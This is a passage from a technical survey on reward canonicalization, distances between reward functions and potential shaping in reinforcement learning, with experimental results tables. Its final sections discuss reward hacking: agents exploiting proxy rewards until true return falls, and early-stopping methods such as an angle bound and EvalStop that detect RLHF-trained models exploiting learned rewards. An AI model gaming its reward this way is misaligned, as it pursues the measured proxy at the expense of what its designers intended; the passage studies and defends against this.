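| Canonicalization | L2 norm throughout | L1 norm throughout | L2 rescaling, weighted L2 gap |
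|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.633 |
| Smallest norm, shaping only | 0.778 | 0.815 | 0.814 |
| Mean-centering (EPIC) | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.814 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.826 |
| Value levelling, shaping only | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| Value levelling, shaping and redistribution | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.856 |

The comparison between the smallest-norm rule (MinimalPotential) and value levelling without redistribution (VALPotential) is the closest thing to a direct test of orthogonal against oblique projection. With the L2 norm throughout, their correlations with regret are 0.778 and 0.782. For L1, the smallest-norm rule apparently minimizes the L1 norm and so is no longer the orthogonal projection, which leaves only the six combinations with L2 rescaling as relevant. Value levelling did better in five, by 0.004 to 0.040, and worse in one, by 0.009. The smallest possible norm therefore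 gave no visible advantage in predicting regret.

The experiment was poorly suited to revealing a difference between the projections. A reward in these environments has 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 dimensions. Of these, 3,968 are redistribution, 32 are shaping, and the remaining 96 affect how policies are ranked. The rules that remove only shaping keep the redistribution, so most of what they measure has no effect on behaviour. This also explains why removing redistribution raised the correlation much more than changing the projection did.

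Random rewards also hide the difference between projections. When a reward is made of independent random numbers, the average over the 128 transitions leaving a state is close to zero, so both projections subtract little. The expected squared length is only about 0.7% larger after mean-centering than after least squares, although it can be up to 90% larger at this discount factor. With L2 rescaling, the correlations for the two projections never differ by more than 0.001. The projections could differ more on human-designed rewards with large, systematic differences between states.

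The choice of norm had a larger effect. The 36 versions of full value levelling that include rescaling are all STARC distances, so they are equivalent up to constants, but their correlations ranged from 0.707 to 0.873. For mean-centering, one pair of norms reduced the correlation from 0.778 to 0.052. Shaping-only value levelling with L1 rescaling and a weighted L1 gap had the highest correlation, 0.876. Skalse and colleagues suggest that weighting by probability may partly substitute for removing redistribution, because it ignores impossible transitions and gives less weight to unlikely ones.

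All these figures track regret only for optimal policies, while the theorems cover every change of policy. The experiment also didn't test the best orthogonal candidate, the smallest-norm rule that removes both shaping and redistribution, because it required too much computation.

In a larger, continuous environment, estimation errors can exceed the differences between projections. Skalse and colleagues applied value levelling to Reacher, a simulated arm that moves its tip to a target, and used a neural network to estimate the values. The estimated gap between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90, when it should have been 0. The gap was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. These estimates rank the rewards correctly, but 0.90 on its own wouldn't suggest that the true reward and its shaped copy are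 equivalent.

### Distances from incomplete data

A distance computed from samples also depends on which transitions the samples contain, because no projection can reveal a difference on transitions missing from the data. Gleave and colleagues tested this in a maze with a reward called Mirage, which is identical to the true reward except near one rarely visited place, where it is higher than at the real goal. The EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.00005 on transitions from an expert, 0.017 on transitions from random movement, and 0.397 on a mixture of the two. Agents trained on Mirage scored about −30, compared with about −5 for agents trained on the true reward.

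EPIC distances were much steadier for four ordinary learned rewards in the same maze. Each distance changed by less than a factor of two across the three sources of data, and their order never changed. NPEC distances were far less stable, and the ratio between two of them was 96 to 1 with random movements but 2 to 1 with the expert's.

Nyanhongo and colleagues studied what happens when most transitions are missing. They compared EPIC, DARD and their own SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance) in two simulated worlds, each a 20 × 20 grid, one of which had moving obstacles. In each trial they created a reward and a shaped copy, and had a randomly acting agent collect a separate sample of each. They measured the distance between the two rewards on the transitions that both samples shared, and the correct distance was always zero. They varied the number of episodes from 1 to 2,000 and averaged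 over 200 trials.

When the agent could occasionally jump to a random state, more episodes increased coverage and all three distances fell towards zero, SRRD fastest and EPIC slowest. When it could move only to neighbouring squares, the samples always covered less than 10% of all conceivable transitions. EPIC then did almost as badly as a plain correlation with no canonicalization, while SRRD still did much better than EPIC and DARD.

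This test checks whether a distance recognizes equivalent rewards but not whether it separates different ones, so a formula that always returned zero would score perfectly. Least squares on the shared transitions would also have scored perfectly wherever some reward remained after the projection, because a shaping term restricted to those transitions is still a shaping term. With very few transitions, though, the potential can fit almost any reward exactly, leaving nothing to compare. The study didn't include least squares, and it left out value levelling because of the computation it requires.

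Nyanhongo and colleagues also prove upper limits on the shaping that each method leaves behind when transitions are missing. The limits are 1 for EPIC, 2/3 for DARD and 1/3 for SRRD, each multiplied by the ratio of the largest potential to the largest reward. SRRD's limit is half of DARD's only because the definition of the error divides by the number of terms in the formula, which is eight for SRRD and four for the other two.

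A second experiment did test whether the distances could tell rewards apart. The task was to identify which of several agents a reward came from by finding the most similar labelled rewards. The experiment covered seven domains, including the game StarCraft II, robot manipulation and hospital records. Each domain had one set of hand-specified rewards and three sets inferred from behaviour, each by a different algorithm, giving 28 cases. The table averages the reported accuracies.

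| Rewards | No canonicalization | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-specified (7 cases) | 63.9% | 65.4% | 66.1% | 70.9% |
| Inferred from behaviour (21 cases) | 68.4% | 71.3% | 71.3% | 74.5% |

Over 200 repetitions of each case, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases, than DARD in 24, and than no canonicalization in all 28. Its lead over EPIC was larger for the hand-specified rewards, some of which contained deliberately added shaping. Nyanhongo and colleagues suspect that some of the variation in rewards inferred from behaviour isn't potential shaping. If so, no projection onto a complement of the shaping subspace would remove it.

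## Whether the choice of projection matters in training

Equivalent rewards have the same best policy, but a learning algorithm may find that policy quickly under one reward and slowly, or never, under another. This can happen because the algorithm starts from arbitrary estimates, usually stores its estimates in a network that can't represent them exactly, and learns from a limited number of steps with limited computation.

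### Why equivalent rewards train differently

A simple policy-gradient algorithm runs the current policy and makes each action taken more likely, in proportion to the discounted return that followed. Adding the shaping term of a potential Φ lowers the return that follows a visit to state s by Φ(s), whichever action the agent took. This leaves the average update unchanged but can make single updates much noisier. For example, adding 1 to every reward at γ = 0.99 raises every return by 100. The algorithm then strongly reinforces both good and bad actions, and the difference between them shows up only over a large sample.

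Q-learning, another common method, estimates the return from taking each action in each state and acting well afterwards. Wiewiora proved in 2003 that training on R + GΦ produces the same behaviour as training on R with Φ(s) added to every starting estimate in state s. Removing the shaping term GΦ therefore has the same effect as subtracting Φ(s) from every starting estimate in state s. If all the estimates start at zero, the first update moves each one towards the reward on that transition, so the representative determines which action looks better at first. For reward A, the best policy moves out of state 1 and stays in state 2, and under that policy the true value is 1 for state 1 and 2 for state 2.

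| Representative of reward A | Equivalent starting values | First lead of moving over staying in state 1 | First lead of staying over moving in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1/5, −1/10, 7/10, −2/5) | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| (−1/8, 1/8, 5/8, −5/8) | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| (0, 1, 0, −2) | 0, 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (−2, −3, 0, 0) | 4, 2 | −1 | 0 |

The shortest representative gives only a weak hint in state 1. The reward (0, 1, 0, −2) has about seven times its squared length and gives a much stronger hint, while (−2, −3, 0, 0) points the wrong way. A short reward is therefore not necessarily easy to learn from.

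Müller and Kudenko show that the first update raises an estimate only if the reward exceeds 1 − γ times the starting estimate. In a 25 × 25 grid, they used the optimal value function as the potential, so that the best actions earned zero and all others earned less. Q-learning converged quickly when its estimates started at zero, but had not converged after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. They also shifted the potential by a constant in Mountain Car, where every step earns −1 until a car climbs out of a valley. Of the settings they tried, the agent solved the task reliably only with no shift or with a shift that cancelled the −1, and the cancelling shift gave better policies.

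Many current algorithms also train a value network, the critic, and update the policy from its TD errors. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, point out that if shaping adds GΦ to the reward and the critic's output falls by Φ, every TD error stays the same. With a perfect critic, the choice of representative would therefore not affect the policy updates. The choice matters while the critic is still wrong, if its network can't represent the shifted values, or if the program rescales rewards or mishandles the end of an episode.

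### A navigation experiment

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured the effect with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm with a critic. Their agent crosses a 9 × 9 grid to reach a goal, passing through the single gap in a wall or a line of lava. The agent has no memory and sees only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 patch of the grid. Stepping into lava ends the episode, and only reaching the goal earns a reward.

The study comprised 160 runs of three million steps each, with ten random seeds per condition, and the researchers registered their main comparisons in advance. Only the reward differed between conditions. One condition had no shaping, another based the potential on the straight-line distance to the goal, and another based it on the shortest path around obstacles. These rewards are equivalent apart from a small leftover at the 324-step limit. The table shows the average area under the success curve, which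 ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher for faster learning.

| Obstacle and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

In the lava task, the shortest-path potential beat no shaping with both the smaller view (p = 0.007) and the larger one, where the result was borderline (p = 0.0499). In the wall task with the smaller view, the straight-line potential slowed learning (p = 0.002). Three of the ten shortest-path runs in that setting never learned, and the other seven did well.

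More episodes also ended in lava early in training when the reward was shaped. In the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 53% of episodes ended in lava with the straight-line potential, compared with 29% with the shortest-path potential and 23% with no shaping. Both potentials were negative away from the goal and zero in terminal states, so stepping into lava gave an immediate bonus. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gave about 0.5 for a step into lava and at most about 0.12 for a step towards the goal. The bonus gives no advantage over a whole episode, because the discounted shaping total is the same whether the agent dies or succeeds.

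In the runs that never learned, the agent went round in loops. Under a negative potential, standing still earns a small bonus at every step, and in the failed runs an episode that timed out collected more undiscounted reward (2.51 to 2.77) than one that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14). Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested whether this bonus caused the failures by shifting the potential so that standing still was penalized. Two of ten runs still never learned, so the cause remains unknown.

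None of these rewards came from a projection, and the study covers only two small tasks with one PPO configuration. It still shows that training can go very differently under equivalent rewards. It also shows a drawback of canonicalization, since an exact projection would turn all three rewards into the same one, discarding the helpful hint in the shortest-path potential along with the harmful one in the straight-line potential.

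### Projecting a set of possible rewards

Liu and colleagues use projection for robust training, in which the designer doesn't fully trust the base reward. The agent maximizes its return under the worst reward in a set U around the base reward:

max over π of ( min over R̃ in U of J(π, R̃) ).

U contains every reward whose discrepancy from the base reward is within a chosen limit. Liu and colleagues replace each reward in U with its representative so that the adversary doesn't move among equivalent rewards as it searches U.

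An exact projection leaves the value of this problem unchanged if every potential it removes is zero at the start state. Each reward in U then gives any policy the same return as its representative does, so every policy's lowest return is the same over U and over the projected set.

The condition on the start state matters because the adversary compares returns under different rewards. Suppose the agent starts in state 1 and U contains only reward A and (1, 1, 0, 1), which is 1 minus reward A on every transition. A policy that earns J under A earns 2 − J under the other reward. J never exceeds 1, so the return under A is never the higher of the two, and the agent should maximize J by moving once and then staying. Least squares with equal weights changes the two returns to J − 0.4 and 0.4 − J. The lower of these is greatest at J = 0.4, so the robust policy changes. Liu and colleagues avoid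 this problem by setting the start potential to zero, or by penalizing its square when a network represents the potential.

An experiment in a small grid world tested the idea with an explicit adversary. U was a ball of radius 5 in the squared norm, and the projection was orthogonal. Training reached a substantially higher worst-case return with the projection than without it. Without the projection, a persistent share of the adversary's updates went in shaping directions.

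This benefit depends on an imprecise search. For a ball, the worst reward is found by rescaling the policy's occupancy measure so its length equals the radius, then subtracting it from the base reward. If the start potential is zero, the occupancy measure is perpendicular to all the remaining shaping terms, so an exact adversary would never move along them.

For their example with two actions, Liu and colleagues also estimate how many trials an adversary that can only try out rewards would need to find the worst difference between the two rewards in a narrow band. They put the number at about 20 along the line of representatives and 16,000 in the original plane. The larger figure assumes that the search must cover the plane evenly in both directions. But random points from the band would do almost as well as random points from the line, because the differences between their two rewards are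 spread almost as evenly.

### Robust training without an adversary

Projecting every reward the adversary considers would take too much computation in larger tasks. Liu and colleagues avoid this with a known shortcut. For some discrepancies, the worst-case return equals the return under the base reward plus a bonus for random behaviour, minus a constant. One can then project only the base reward and train on it plus the bonus, using PPO.

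The shortcut removes the adversary from the algorithm, so any gains in these tasks can't come from saving the adversary's steps. With the start potential at zero, projection also leaves each policy's objective value unchanged. The gains must therefore come from how PPO learns from equivalent rewards.

Liu and colleagues represent each class by the member with the smallest discrepancy and argue that this choice matches the projection to the geometry of U. The potential is a network with two hidden layers, which the program usually refits with five gradient steps per batch.

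The published loss for this fit estimates the discrepancy from a sample of actions. The shaping term comes out of the logarithm in this estimate, as it does in the exact discrepancy, so gradient steps on the potential do not depend on the reward. Shaping the base reward beforehand would therefore leave the fitted potential unchanged. The output would keep all the added shaping, so a rule that follows this formula is not a canonicalization.

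Liu and colleagues report that performance suffered when they sampled very few actions, particularly on the Hopper task. In the formula, the number of sampled actions has no effect on the gradient, so the program may differ from the formula.

### Comparing projections on simulated robots

Liu and colleagues compared training with their matched rule to training without projection on eight tasks: five simulated robots, two Atari games and a robot hand that manipulates a pen. They tested two versions of the bonus on each task. One rewards randomness directly and the other penalizes distance from a uniform reference policy, so the two differ mainly in strength. The matched rule increased the average return in every case, from 9.2% on Humanoid to 107.7% on HalfCheetah. Training took roughly 10% to 25% longer.

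Another experiment compared ways of choosing the potential. During training on the Walker2d robot, the program added a random bonus averaging 3 whenever the reward was zero or negative, so that walking backwards could be rewarded. The table covers the version that rewards randomness directly. It shows the average return under the original reward over five seeds, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Potential removed | Return on Walker2d |
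|---|---|
| None | −259.59 ± 16.07 |
| Random | −226.17 ± 36.72 |
| Squared-norm projection | −199.04 ± 9.37 |
| Matched rule | −188.14 ± 9.26 |

The squared-norm rule is an orthogonal projection weighted by the current policy's discounted visits. Its interval overlaps with that of the matched rule, and their means differ by 10.9, with a margin of error of about 13 if the runs are independent. Both rules are clearly better than no projection. The random potential isn't clearly better, because its results vary so much. It came from an untrained network, so it tests whether arbitrary shaping helps rather than how another projection performs.

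Repeating the comparison on five robots with each of the two bonuses gives ten cases. The squared-norm projection had a higher mean than no projection in all ten. The matched rule had a higher mean than the squared norm in every case except Humanoid with the randomness bonus, where the squared norm scored 474 against 446. The intervals for the two rules overlapped on every robot except Hopper, where the matched rule scored 2,288 against 1,492 with one bonus and 2,638 against 2,016 with the other.

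To check that the gain came from the shaping they had removed, Liu and colleagues added it back in steps on Walker2d:

| Fraction of removed shaping added back | Return |
|---|---|
| 0 | −188.14 ± 9.26 |
| 0.25 | −197.40 ± 15.33 |
| 0.5 | −206.74 ± 12.21 |
| 0.75 | −251.62 ± 19.00 |
| 1 | −259.59 ± 16.07 |

The steady decline is good evidence that this shaping term slowed PPO on this task, but it doesn't show that the matched representative is the best member of its class. Subtracting more than the fitted term might have raised the return further, and the experiment didn't try fractions below zero.

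These results support removing a fitted shaping term before training, but they give little evidence about which projection is best. The comparison leaves out value levelling, mean-centering and orthogonal projection with fixed weights. It doesn't vary the critic's starting values, which could favour one representative over another. It also doesn't add random shaping to the base reward before training to test whether each rule gives equivalent rewards the same output.

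### When to stop optimizing a proxy

An earlier method uses projection to decide how long to train. Designers often have to optimize a proxy because they can't specify the true reward. The true return may rise at first and then fall as the agent exploits the differences between the two rewards. This pattern is known as Goodhart's law. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports such a fall in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments in small environments.

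The method projects the proxy orthogonally onto the directions in which the policies' occupancy measures differ. Call the result P. The designer supplies an upper bound θ on the angle between P and the projection of the true reward. Suppose that the next training step would change the occupancy measure by a vector d, and let φ be the angle between d and P. The proxy return then rises by ‖d‖‖P‖ cos φ. Since the true reward could point up to θ further away from d, the step is safe only if φ + θ is at most 90°, which means that cos φ is at least sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop before the first step for which

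(gain in proxy return) / ‖d‖ < ‖P‖ sin θ.

In the two-state environment, let reward A be the proxy and let the agent start in state 1. The step from always staying to moving once and then staying makes an angle of 61° with P, so it is safe if θ is at most 29°. The reward (1, 0, 1, 0), which gives 1 for every stay, lies 53° from A, and the same step lowers its return from 2 to 1. The step from always moving to moving once and then staying makes an angle of 17° with P, so it is safe if θ is at most 73°.

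If the bound is correct, the true return can't fall before the agent stops. When the proxy gain per unit of distance declines throughout training, as it does if the algorithm always climbs in the steepest direction, the stopping point is also guaranteed to have the best worst-case true return of any policy along the path.

In the experiments, the rule prevented the fall in every case, but it often stopped training too early. The average loss of reward ranged from 10% to 44%, depending on the type and size of the environment, and tended to be lower for small angles. The true reward was known in these tests, but in practice a designer has to estimate θ, and an estimate that is too low can make the result as bad as training without early stopping. Estimating occupancy measures in large environments also takes a lot of computation.

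The experiments didn't compare projections, and the argument doesn't require equal weights. One can project using weights w(t) and measure the length of d as √(Σ d(t)²/w(t)). The guarantee still holds, but θ is a different angle, so the same bound in degrees may stop training at a different point.

There seem to be no direct tests of the angle rule on larger tasks, and later methods limit reward hacking in other ways. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) keeps the agent's occupancy measure close to that of a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains against a worst-case reward computed from estimated occupancy measures.

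*EvalStop* (2026) also stops training early, but it uses a separate evaluation of the model instead of a bound on an angle. It concerns models trained on rewards learned from human feedback. The method stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs, and 98.3% of the runs it stopped were exploiting the reward. A rule that stopped training when the loss leveled off stopped 24.7% of healthy runs and only 38.3% of those exploiting the reward.
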